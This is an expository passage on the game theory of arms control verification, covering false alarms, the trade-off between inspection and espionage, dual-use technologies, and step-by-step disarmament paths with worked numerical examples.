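Inspectors who act on weaker evidence miss fewer violations but falsely accuse more compliant states, so detection probability alone is a poor measure of a verification system. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) pointed out that an inspector who always accuses the other side never misses a violation. He proposed plotting the chance of accusing a cheater against the chance of accusing an innocent state, for every standard of proof the inspector might adopt. Changing the standard moves the inspector along the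 resulting curve. Better sensors or access shift the curve itself, so the inspector can catch more cheaters while making fewer false accusations.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance less rewarding. Suppose an accusation always restarts the race. If inspectors accuse an innocent state with probability f and a cheater with probability h, complying is worth 3 − 2f and cheating is worth 5 − 4h. Deterrence then requires h to be at least 0.5 + f/2, so a 10 percent false-alarm rate raises the required chance of detection from 50 to 55 percent. If inspectors relax their standard of proof and false alarms rise by ten percentage points, the chance of detecting a cheater must rise by at least five points to avoid weakening deterrence.

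In Avenhaus and Krieger's analysis, the inspector does best with the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters cheating. A lower rate means missing too many violations, and a higher one only adds false accusations. Sometimes no rate can deter cheating, as in an example where a caught cheater loses 10. The right rate deters a state that would gain 4 or 6 by cheating undetected, but no rate deters one that would gain 12.

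O'Neill showed that better verification can produce less clear evidence. He compared two systems that each signal either guilt or innocence, and worked out how often the inspected state would cheat under each.

| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a guilty signal if the state cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a guilty signal if it complied | 20% | 10% |
| How often the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
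| Chance that it cheated, given a guilty signal | 63% | 50% |

Under the better system, the state cheats so rarely that half of all guilty signals are false, so a guilty signal leaves the inspector completely unsure whether the state cheated. The inspector is still much better off, because there is far less cheating. O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. He thought this was the wrong standard, and that earlier administrations had been right to ask whether they could respond in time to militarily significant cheating.

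Better verification can also increase cheating. Suppose a seismic network flags possible nuclear tests, and a new treaty clause allows inspectors to drill for radioactivity at each flagged site. False accusations almost disappear, but the inspectors may still miss some explosions. A side whose system is strongest at avoiding false alarms has reason to be more cautious about accusing, and the other side may cheat more as a result. In one of O'Neill's examples, an improvement of this kind raises cheating from 12.5 to 14.3 percent, yet both sides prefer the improved system.

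### What a false alarm costs, and when to forgive it

A small false-alarm rate can do a lot of damage over a long agreement. Suppose, as an illustration, that each period is worth 3 under compliance and 1 in a race, and that governments use a discount factor of 0.95, which means that they value each period 5 percent less than the one before. Permanent compliance is then worth 3/0.05 = 60, and a permanent race 20. Now let a complying state face a 2 percent chance per period of a false alarm that ends the agreement for good. The value V of complying satisfies

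V = 3 + 0.95 × (0.98V + 0.02 × 20), which gives V ≈ 49.

The agreement lasts 50 periods on average, and false alarms eliminate more than a quarter of its gain over an arms race. If the chance of a false alarm in each period were 10 percent, V would be only 34.

States can limit the damage by responding less drastically to alarms. If an alarm suspends the agreement for three periods, after which both sides return to compliance, V rises to about 58. The suspension must still be long enough to deter cheating. Assume that a violation brings the cheater 5 instead of 3 for one period, that inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing it, and that the agreement continues if they do not. A suspension reduces the cheater's expected total by about 5.4, and cheating raises the chance of a suspension from 2 to 50 percent. The expected loss, discounted by one period, is 0.95 × 0.48 × 5.4, or about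 2.5, which exceeds the immediate gain of 2. With a two-period suspension the expected loss would be only 1.7, so three periods is the shortest suspension that deters cheating.

Like any threat of future punishment, the threat of suspension deters only violations that the victim can survive. Even a temporary return to an arms race could also leave both sides with new weapons to destroy.

States can also check an alarm before acting on it. If a second inspection also had a 2 percent false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first one's, only one innocent period in 2,500 would end in a false finding. V would then be almost 60, even if such a finding ended the agreement permanently. But the second inspection takes time. In the earlier example of a six-month rebuild, inspectors had a three-month window. If confirmation takes one month, they have two months left for the initial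 discovery, and the required detection rate rises from 0.23 to 0.35 a month. Slower rebuilding would leave more time to confirm an alarm before making an accusation.

### When to reveal what one knows

Governments also learn about each other from how they behave under an agreement. In the 1960s, Maschler and Robert Aumann studied this problem for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. As Sorin explains in *Reviews and Comments*, their basic model has two players who play the same game repeatedly, but only one knows which game it is. Each sees the other's moves, so the informed player reveals some of its knowledge whenever it acts on it.

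Suppose a state knows which of two sites is suitable for secret work, and its rival can watch one site per period. The state gains 1 whenever it works at the suitable site unobserved. Its rival learns afterwards where it worked, but not whether the work was useful. If the state always uses the suitable site, the rival soon works out which one it is and watches it from then on, so the gain falls to zero. The state does better if it ignores what it knows and chooses a site at random each period, which gains it 1/4 per period on average.

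In other situations, the state does worse by hiding what it knows. Suppose it knows that one of two sites is dangerous, and it loses 1 whenever both sides send people there in the same period. If it always uses the other site, it reveals which one is dangerous but loses nothing. If it instead picked a site at random each period to keep the secret, and its rival also picked at random, it would lose 1/4 per period on average.

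Aumann's *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament* (2025), a republished chapter from this work, also covers a case in which the informed side should disclose only part of what it knows. It can do this by choosing its moves at random, with odds that depend on what it knows. These results concern pure conflicts, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns also studied games in which both sides could gain from cooperating. According to Sorin, they found that incomplete information, distrust and the possibility of cheating can still make cooperation impossible.

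## When inspection itself endangers the inspected state

Governments rarely see inspections as harmless, even when they comply, because an inspector looking for banned weapons also sees things the agreement does not cover. The inspection games in the previous section assume that a visit does not harm a state that complies. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so visits would have provided reassurance, but also opportunities to spy. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

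Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict between reassurance and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

### Two requirements on monitoring

In the model, two states bargain over a set of disputed issues. One could arm, and the other might inspect it. In each period, the inspecting state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to allow inspections, whether to accept the offer, and whether to work secretly on new arms. Each period of work costs something and may fail. Success is visible at once, but until then the inspecting state has to rely on its own intelligence, plus inspectors if the other state has let them in.

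Without a deal, the second state stays closed to inspection and builds weapons, because new weapons would win it a better settlement. In a deal, it promises not to arm and its rival makes more generous offers. Both can accept these terms because they avoid the losses from arming and conflict. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter secret arming without giving the inspecting state such an advantage that it would rather attack or rearm than keep the deal.

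Let λ be the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, k its cost, τ the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded, and δ the weight the state gives to the next period relative to this one. Let V be the state's payoff from keeping the deal, N its payoff with the new arms and P its payoff if caught, all counted from the next period. It complies if

V ≥ λN + (1 − λ)[τP + (1 − τ)V] − k/δ.

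Suppose the disputed issues are worth 10 in total. Without a deal the states race, which wastes 1 and leaves 5 for the inspecting state and 4 for the inspected state. New arms would be worth 8 to the inspected state, each attempt to acquire them costs 0.36 and succeeds 20 percent of the time, and δ is 0.9. If national intelligence alone detects 10 percent of attempts, the inspected state needs at least 5.4 to comply. The inspecting state will not accept less than the 5 it could get by racing. Together they need 10.4, which exceeds the 10 available.

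Inspectors can raise τ, but what they learn may also help their own government in a conflict. The table compares harmless inspections with two kinds that shift conflict payoffs from the inspected state to its rival. Every ten percentage points of added detection shift 0.1 of those payoffs in the "reveal a little" column and 0.3 in the last column. The inspected state never accepts less than 4.4, which it can get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

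| Chance of detection per period | Total needed if inspections are harmless | If they reveal a little | If they reveal a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no inspectors) | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 30% | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| 70% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 10.2 | 11.8 |

A deal is possible wherever the total is 10 or less. If inspections reveal a little, this happens when the chance of detection is between 30 and 70 percent. Above 70 percent, the inspecting state would need such a large share in return for not using what it had learned that too little would be left for the other state. If inspections reveal a lot, no deal is possible at any chance of detection, and raising that chance from 30 to 50 percent moves the states further from agreement.

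Detection that needs no access doesn't have this drawback. If better satellites raised the first row from 10 to 25 percent, the states in this example could make a deal without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections reveal nothing of military value, some level of monitoring always makes a deal possible, even when one state can arm quickly and the other responds slowly. The earlier finding that no detection rate is enough without a response window differs because its formula kept the payoff from compliance fixed and assumed an evenly matched race. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that can arm quickly would do well in an open race, so its rival has to offer it a better settlement for staying out of one. With perfect monitoring, the rival is then no worse off than it would have been without a deal.

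The model leaves out false alarms and the cost of running inspections, which Coe and Vaynman consider small next to the cost of arming. In an extension where both states can arm and inspect each other, no deal is possible if either state faces too severe a trade-off.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors were supposed to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman, who rely heavily on a 2018 article by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein resisted inspection because he feared being overthrown. The United States was supporting his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and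 to the Special Security Office, the agency that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him.

The best evidence is a set of captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the obstruction occurred at sites linked to his security, but these were also plausible places to hide weapons, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of motive. Coe and Vaynman's claim that inspections that did not endanger the regime would have averted the 2003 war is harder to accept, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and the United States was already trying to remove Saddam's government.

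Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected its ordinary sources to notice any large excess over the limits. A country could quickly turn conscripts and civilian aircraft factories to military use. Inspectors could have checked them, as Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown, but Britain refused to let inspectors in. Admiralty and cabinet papers show that ministers feared exposing how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen.

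These papers are good evidence of British motives, since ministers were writing for each other. But they don't fit the model perfectly, because one of Britain's main worries was that transparency would make France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. That is a real danger, but the model concerns a different one, in which an inspecting state uses what it learns to attack.

Coe and Vaynman compare two failed Cold War negotiations with two later successes. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. SALT I, signed in 1972, succeeded without inspections. It limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, rather than the missiles inside them.

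In the early 1980s, Washington demanded that inspectors looking for intermediate-range missiles be allowed into any relevant site at any time. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. Washington dropped the demand after officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American plants. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned these missiles, instead let each side continuously monitor the gates of one of the other's production facilities for a limited number of years. The Soviet plant made the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. A sensor measured the second stage through the canister, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without seeing the rest of the design.

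Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political members concluded that the military mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, and they outvoted him.

Comparing similar negotiations is a better test than studying any one of them, but other factors also changed between them. The 1964 freeze would have locked in a Soviet disadvantage in numbers, and by 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was in power. In all three cases, officials who opposed a deal for other reasons could also cite the risk of espionage instead. Confidential records reduce this problem but don't remove it. The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over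 two centuries, but nobody has estimated how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### Missile silos and biotechnology

Some weapons are easier to inspect safely than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to two properties of the underlying technology. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military use from its civilian use, which depends on how similar the two versions look, how similarly they are developed and deployed, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If military use is hard to distinguish, inspectors need more access, and if the technology is widely used, each visit reveals more information unrelated to the agreement.

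Missile silos are easy to identify and can be monitored without exposing much else. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, so observers had trouble telling them apart even when they could see them. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Both still did only a few specialised jobs, so monitoring them revealed little else. Vaynman and Volpe therefore attribute the success of SALT I partly to a change in the rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman's earlier article credited better satellites.

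Biotechnology is hard to inspect without exposing secrets. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as Daley notes, and the plant around it may contain valuable commercial processes. An inspector would need close access to tell what the equipment was for, and would learn a good deal about the company by getting it. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification regime, partly because of this problem and partly because of disputes over export controls and biodefence.

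The table gives examples of all four combinations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with satellite monitoring and, later, inspections | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons, modern biotechnology: no agreement, or none with verification |

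Nuclear technology shows why integration matters in its own right. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so verification requires inspectors on site. States accepted them because inspectors touring a nuclear plant learn little about tanks or aircraft. When West Germany objected to inspections in 1967, it was worried about industrial espionage in its nuclear industry, not about its wider defences.

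Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for 29 cases in all. They judged that 23 cases strongly supported their theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral. That record is impressive, but they classified both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and the most favourable combination contains only two cases. They also count the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, although states may have had little interest in one.

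### When observing a rival reduces arms

Older work reached a more optimistic conclusion about transparency. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of Competitive Arms Accumulation* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 1990) uses a differential game to study two countries that divide their resources between weapons and civilian life. In this type of game, players adjust their choices continuously as stocks build up. An earlier version, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Competitive Model of Arms Accumulation*, describes the countries as a market economy in the West and a planned economy in the East. Each country's security depends on the difference between its own weapons stock and its rival's.

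If the countries cooperated, they would stop investing in weapons. If they do not cooperate, they end up with fewer weapons and higher welfare when they can observe each other's stocks than when each has to commit to a building programme that cannot respond to what the rival turns out to have.

Suppose a weapon costs 1 and adds 1.5 to its owner's security if the rival does not respond. Building it in secret is then worthwhile. If the rival would see it and build half a weapon in reply, the gain falls to 0.75, which is less than the weapon's cost.

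The two results differ because observation reveals different things in each model. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, a country learns how many weapons its rival has but nothing that would help it fight. In Coe and Vaynman's, an inspection that confirms compliance can also expose targets and weaknesses. Without that side effect, their model also favours transparency, as the "harmless" column above shows. Battleships under construction were close to the first case, since a rival could count them from outside the shipyard, and Saddam's palaces were close to the second.

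### Revealing compliance and little else

The most direct remedy is an inspector who belongs to neither side and reports only whether the state is complying. If nothing else leaked, the last column of the first table would become the "harmless" one. But both states must trust the inspector. The inspecting state has to believe that the third party would report a violation by the other side. The inspected state has to believe that its rival's spies have not joined the team, a condition the UN inspections in Iraq did not meet.

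Managed access limits what inspectors can see rather than which countries they come from. The inspected state may protect sensitive items but must show its compliance in some other way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for instance, it may cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose at random a limited number of buildings to inspect.

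Each restriction makes violations harder to detect. If inspectors may enter three of ten buildings and a violation is hidden in one, they have a 30 percent chance of choosing the right building. If one building can also be declared off limits, a cheating host can hide its weapons there.

Other agreements have limited where inspections could take place or how long they could continue. Inspectors under the Korean armistice could count arriving weapons only at designated ports, and the INF Treaty ended its inspections after a set period. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that gap because inspections there could have given the United States targets for a future attack. Monitoring only needs to be good enough to deter cheating, and demanding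 perfect monitoring may prevent any agreement.

Instruments can do some of this filtering, as the INF sensor did for missiles. Researchers have tried to do the same for warheads with measurements that hide design data. Daley, writing mainly about monitoring AI data centres, proposes that the inspected state be able to verify what an instrument collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that this controls only the agreed channel. A rival can combine a series of harmless reports with satellite images and public records, or store them until its methods of analysis improve. Better analysis therefore helps to detect cheating but also makes states more reluctant to supply the data.

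A more drastic remedy is to ban the civilian activity that provides cover. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles. This would have made mechanised armies slow to create and easy to spot, but at enormous cost to the powers' economies. Taylor similarly proposes banning civilian as well as military nuclear activity. That would cost much less because nuclear technology has few civilian uses, though countries that depend on it for electricity would have to replace their power stations.

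## Disarming in steps: when a path to fewer weapons exists

Two states may agree on how far to disarm and who will inspect them, but still have no safe way to get there. Whichever disarms first is exposed until the other follows, and the other may then prefer not to. Computer scientists Yuan Deng and Vincent Conitzer studied when disarming in steps can solve this problem. In their model, two players take turns giving something up permanently. When one of them stops, they play whatever game is left.

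### Giving up options in turn

*Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) begins with a prisoner's dilemma that has an extra option called Painful. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is best for each player whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. If A gave up defection but B kept it and defected, A would respond with Painful, because 0.5 is better than 0, and both would get 0.5. B does better by giving up defection too, because cooperating is then the best choice for both, and each gets 3.

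The path depends on Painful being available, even though nobody plays it. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, once A had given up defection, B could defect safely and get 4 instead of 3, so A would never go first. A state that disarms therefore has to keep some way of hurting a rival that doesn't follow.

### Testing each step

A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Deng and Conitzer prove that a path can work only if, at every step, the security level of the player about to move is no higher than its payoff from the final outcome. A player with a higher security level would stop and take the better payoff. When the condition holds, the other player can deter it from stopping by threatening to hold it down to its security level.

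In the example, A can guarantee itself 0.5 at the start by defecting, since the worst B can do in reply is play Painful. After A has given up defection, B can also guarantee itself 0.5 by defecting. Both figures are below 3, so the path passes.

A year later, Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games with Resources*, replaced abstract options with weapons. Each weapon has a value to the state that uses it and does a certain amount of harm to the rival, and these effects add up. A state's security level is the value of its own useful weapons minus the harm all the rival's weapons could do.

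Suppose states A and B each have two weapons, x and y. Using either weapon reduces the rival's payoff by 2, but only x benefits its user, by 1. Without disarmament, the best equilibrium is for both states to use only x, which leaves each with −1. Complete disarmament would give each 0. The states can reach it if A scraps x, then B scraps both weapons, then A scraps y.

- At the start, A's security level is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3.
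- After A scraps x, B's security level is 1 − 2 = −1.
- After B scraps both weapons, A's security level is 0.

None of these is above 0, so neither state gains by stopping. A can risk giving up x first because it still has y to retaliate with.

The threat to retaliate must also be credible. If using y lowered A's payoff by 1, A would not carry out the threat, and B could keep x and gain 1. Deng and Conitzer therefore give a stricter version of the test, which ignores threats a state would not want to carry out. The threat to rearm after a violation is also not credible when the victim would rather stay behind in weapons than return to an arms race.

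### Halving a weapon that cannot be traded whole

If each state has only x, and x is indivisible, there is no path to fewer weapons. Once A has scrapped its weapon, B gets 1 by keeping its own and 0 by scrapping it. A foresees this and does not disarm, so both remain at −1.

If x is divisible, the states can take turns halving their stocks. After A's cut in round k, A has 1/2^k of its original stock and B still has twice as much as A. If they stopped there, their payoffs would be (−3/2^k, 0). If they stopped after B's cut, their payoffs would be (−1/2^k, −1/2^k).

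| Round | Payoffs if they stop after A's cut | Payoffs if they stop after B's cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.75, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.375, 0 | −0.125, −0.125 |

B can never get more than 0 by stopping, and both sides approach 0 if they continue. A faces the greatest danger in the first round, when a halt would leave it with −1.5, worse than the −1 it started with. From the second round on, even a badly timed halt leaves A better off than it was at the start.

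If the two states start with equal stocks, A can cut its stock by at most half without giving B a reason to stop. Because a rival's weapons do a state twice as much harm as its own weapons do good, a state gains by stopping only if it has more than twice as much as its rival. Each state can therefore safely cut to half of what its rival has. This allows a faster schedule in which A cuts to 1/2, B goes straight from its full stock to 1/4, A cuts to 1/8, and so on. Both states fall below one percent of their original stocks after eight cuts in total, compared with 14 if each state only halves its own stock each time.

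Smaller steps expose a state less but take longer. If each cut were only 10 percent, a halt after A's opening cut would leave A with −1.1 instead of −1.5, but the states would need 88 cuts to get below one percent. Suppose inspectors have a 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm at each cut. The chance of at least one false alarm would then be 25 percent over 14 cuts and 83 percent over 88. If a false alarm could end the process, very small steps could make disarmament less likely to succeed.

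Weapons come in whole units, though a large stock is nearly divisible. Two states with 1,000 missiles each could get down to one apiece in about ten rounds of halving. They would then face the original problem, because neither can scrap half a missile. This hardly matters if the last missile is worth a thousandth of the original arsenal. But Ford argued that a few weapons matter enormously once nobody else has any. If he is right, the last missile is worth much more than that, and giving it up is the hardest step.

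### How far the steps can go

Deng and Conitzer show that the halving example generalizes. When weapons are divisible, states can approach any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its security level at the start. An outcome is feasible here if no state has to use a weapon that harms the state itself. This result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, under which patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome. But here the states play only once, and a series of disposals replaces the repeated play.

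The result holds for any number of states. With n states and a tolerated error of ε, the number of steps grows no faster than n² × log(1/ε). Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples this limit, and reducing the error from 10 percent to 1 percent doubles it. The 2017 paper's method for two players needed about ten times as many steps for the same improvement in accuracy.

The n² comes from how the 2018 method works. The states take turns cutting to the same remaining fraction, then begin another pass. With more states, each pass has more cuts, and the cuts are smaller because a pass can reduce the remaining fraction by at most 1/n. The method is cautious so that no state gets stuck at a point where any further cut would tempt a state to stop. With two states and weapon x, a pass leaves each with three quarters of what it had.

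States may not take a path to fewer weapons even when one exists. Another equilibrium always exists in which no state disarms, because a state that expects its rival to stop disarming at once has nothing to gain by starting.

Another limit appears if states care about their security during the process as well as after it. In Deng and Conitzer's model, all payoffs come at the end. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who receive a payoff in every period and can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. They give disarmament as one application. Since neither side can take back what it has given up, each can punish the other only by refusing to go further. If both disarmed completely at once, nothing would be left to withhold. Lockwood and Thomas credit Thomas Schelling with making this point in 1960.

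In one of their examples, 1 stands for full disarmament. Each state's cost is half the square of its own level of disarmament, and its benefit equals its rival's level. If both states value each period at 80 percent of the one before, the best path takes them to 0.40 in the first period, then to 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59, in ever smaller steps towards a ceiling of 0.80. Near full disarmament, another joint step brings almost no net benefit, while letting the rival take it alone remains tempting. More patience raises the ceiling, but in this example it always stays below 1.

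### Why finding a path can be hard

When weapons are indivisible, deciding whether a path to a given outcome exists is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed path, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The problem is easy if the path may contain at most two disposals and becomes hard at three.

The difficulty, as one of the proofs shows, is that A's opening disposal has to be worth an exact total. If A scraps more than that, B can gain by stopping. If A scraps less, B won't make the next disposal, because A would still have so much left afterwards that it would rather stop. Suppose the total is 15 and A's weapons are worth 3, 5, 8 and 9. Some combinations add up to 14 or 16, but none add up to 15, so A has no suitable opening move.

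NP-completeness describes how the work of finding a path can grow as problems get larger. It does not mean that paths are rare or that negotiators cannot find them. If each side has ten indivisible weapons or weapon types, a computer could easily check all of the million or so combinations of what the two could have left. With a hundred on each side, it could not check every combination, though many such problems might still have obvious solutions. Unless computer scientists are wrong about these problems, the result means that no simple rule always finds a path when one exists, so negotiators who have tried several sequences without success can't conclude that there is no path.

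The problem is easier here too when weapons are divisible. With two states, a simple rule for what to give up first finds the shortest path, but with many states, finding it is hard again, even if each state has only one kind of weapon.

Real negotiators would probably have more trouble with the numbers that go into the calculation than with the calculation itself. The test assumes both sides know what every weapon is worth to its owner and how much harm it would do. Governments disagree about both, and each government has reason to exaggerate the value of the weapons it offers to scrap.

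### The last step

Halving fails if both states know which cut will be the last. The state due to make that cut would do better to keep its weapons. The other state foresees this and refuses to make the second-to-last cut. The same reasoning applies to each earlier cut, so neither state starts.

Deng and Conitzer's remedy is to toss a public coin after each cut and end the process if it comes up heads, so that neither state knows while making a cut whether it will be the last. The coin must be weighted so that heads is fairly unlikely, and the probability of heads affects how large the cuts can be.

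They work this out for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs in the table above without Painful. The players gradually limit how much they can defect, which can be read as limiting the resources they put into defecting. If the chance of heads is close to zero, each player can safely cut to a third of its previous limit. If the chance is 10 percent, each has to keep at least 37 percent of that limit, and if it is 50 percent, at least two thirds. Once the chance of heads reaches two thirds, no cut is safe.

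A government would probably not let a coin flip decide whether its rival has to disarm next. But governments seldom know which step of an agreement will be the last, because elections, crises and withdrawals can end it at any time. That uncertainty could serve the same purpose as the coin flip, unless a breakdown seems so likely that only small steps are safe.

### When disposals are hard to observe

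These results assume that each state sees exactly what the other has disposed of and that nobody can rearm. In the 2018 paper, Deng and Conitzer leave relaxing these assumptions to future research. A rough calculation with weapon x shows what may happen if the first assumption fails.

Suppose both states have equal stocks and A cuts first. B then pretends to make the same cut but keeps everything. If inspectors notice before A's next cut, A stops. If they don't, A cuts again, and B then stops with its full stock. Assume the deception cannot last longer than this.

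With perfect observation, each state can safely cut its stock by 50 percent at a time. If inspectors have only an even chance of noticing before A's next cut that B has stopped, the largest safe step falls to 38 percent. If they have no chance, it falls to 29 percent. At that size, A still has half as much as B after two cuts, so B gains nothing by stopping.

The longer B can hide its weapons, the smaller the steps must be. If B can remain undetected through three more of A's cuts instead of one, no cut should exceed 16 percent. If it can remain undetected through eleven, the limit is less than 6 percent. If inspectors would never find the hidden weapons, no step is small enough for complete disarmament, because A's stock would eventually fall below half of what B had hidden. Waiting longer between steps gives inspectors more time, so the states can take larger steps. At a detection rate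 of 0.1 a month, a pause of seven months gives inspectors an even chance of discovering the hidden weapons.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) consider promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. For example, each player can promise not to use certain options if the other does the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld ask when this is a safe improvement, meaning that every player is sure to be better off, under mild assumptions such as that nobody chooses an option that is always worse than another. A joint promise not to defect would be a safe improvement in Deng and Conitzer's opening example, since it raises both payoffs from 1 to 3. It would need no steps, because both promises take effect together.

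Finding a safe improvement of this kind is also NP-complete. Even checking a proposed one is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem for which no fast general method is known. Enforcement is the larger difficulty for arms reduction. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or the fear of losing a good reputation could enforce such promises. A court can penalise a company after it breaks a contract, but a later penalty would not protect a state that learns of a hidden missile only when its rival launches it.

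### When states can rearm

Rearmament reduces the safe step because a state that stops disarming can add new weapons to those it still has. Suppose that leftover weapons stay unused unless one side attacks, so that peace is worth 0 to both sides even if they keep some. After A's cut, B could stop disarming, build more weapons and attack before A responds. The table gives the largest cut, as a share of A's current stock, that A can make without making this worthwhile for B. The numbers are again illustrative.

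| Stock each state still has, as a share of the original | No rebuilding | B can rebuild 5% of the original stock | B can rebuild 10% of the original stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Rebuilding barely affects the early cuts, but it eventually prevents further cuts. If B can rebuild 10 percent of its original stock before A responds, neither state can safely go below 10 percent. Fearon's model has a similar floor for the same reason.

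Yet the ability to rearm can also help disarmament. In the working-paper version, *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 1999), each player can undo a small part of its cooperation in every period. This makes cheating more attractive, because a cheater can rearm as well as refuse to disarm further. It also makes punishment harsher, because the victim can rearm too. When players can undo only a little, the harsher punishment outweighs the greater temptation to cheat, and they can cooperate further than if every step were permanent.

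The two results differ because Lockwood and Thomas let both players see every move and reverse course at the same speed. In the table, B rebuilds before A can respond. If A could see the rebuilding at once and match it, B would gain no lead, and A's ability to rearm would deter B.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) describes a variant of the board game Diplomacy for testing how well language models cooperate. This game also lets players rebuild armies. For a simplified board, the paper constructs equilibria in which the players disband their armies, even though a player who deviates may be able to rebuild and seize undefended territory. But every player can see all the armies on the board, so disarmament is easy to verify.

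Secret rebuilding combines both problems, since a cheater that stays hidden longer can build more while its rival keeps disarming. As in the earlier missile example based on Fearon's rule, slower rebuilding or a quicker response lets reductions continue to a lower level.

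## Which weapons to eliminate first

States with several kinds of weapon have to decide which to give up first. A path that passes the security-level test can take many more steps in one order than in another. Some weapons are also harder to check than others, or more dangerous to leave in place.

### Keeping leverage until the end

For two states with divisible weapons, Deng and Conitzer give a rule that reaches the target in the fewest steps. Each state divides the benefit it gets from each of its weapons by the harm that weapon does to the rival, then gives up its weapons in order from the highest ratio to the lowest. Weapons that only harm the rival go last because they are useful only as leverage.

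In an invented example, each state has two weapons. Weapon A is worth 2 to its owner and reduces the rival's payoff by 3, while weapon B is worth 1 and reduces the rival's payoff by 4. The ratio of the owner's gain to the rival's loss is 2/3 for A and 1/4 for B, so the states should eliminate A first. If both states use all their weapons at the start, each gains 3 and loses 7, for a payoff of −4. The target is a payoff of zero for both.

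To keep its rival's security level at zero or below, the state cutting weapons must retain a threat at least as large as the value of its rival's weapons. In the table, each state cuts as far as this limit allows.

| Move | Kept if A goes first | Value to owner | Threat to rival | Kept if B goes first | Value to owner | Threat to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (each state) | All of A and B | 3 | 7 | All of A and B | 3 | 7 |
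| 1, first state | 3/4 of B | 0.75 | 3 | All of A | 2 | 3 |
| 2, second state | 3/16 of B | 0.19 | 0.75 | 2/3 of A | 1.33 | 2 |
| 3, first state | 3/64 of B | 0.05 | 0.19 | 4/9 of A | 0.89 | 1.33 |

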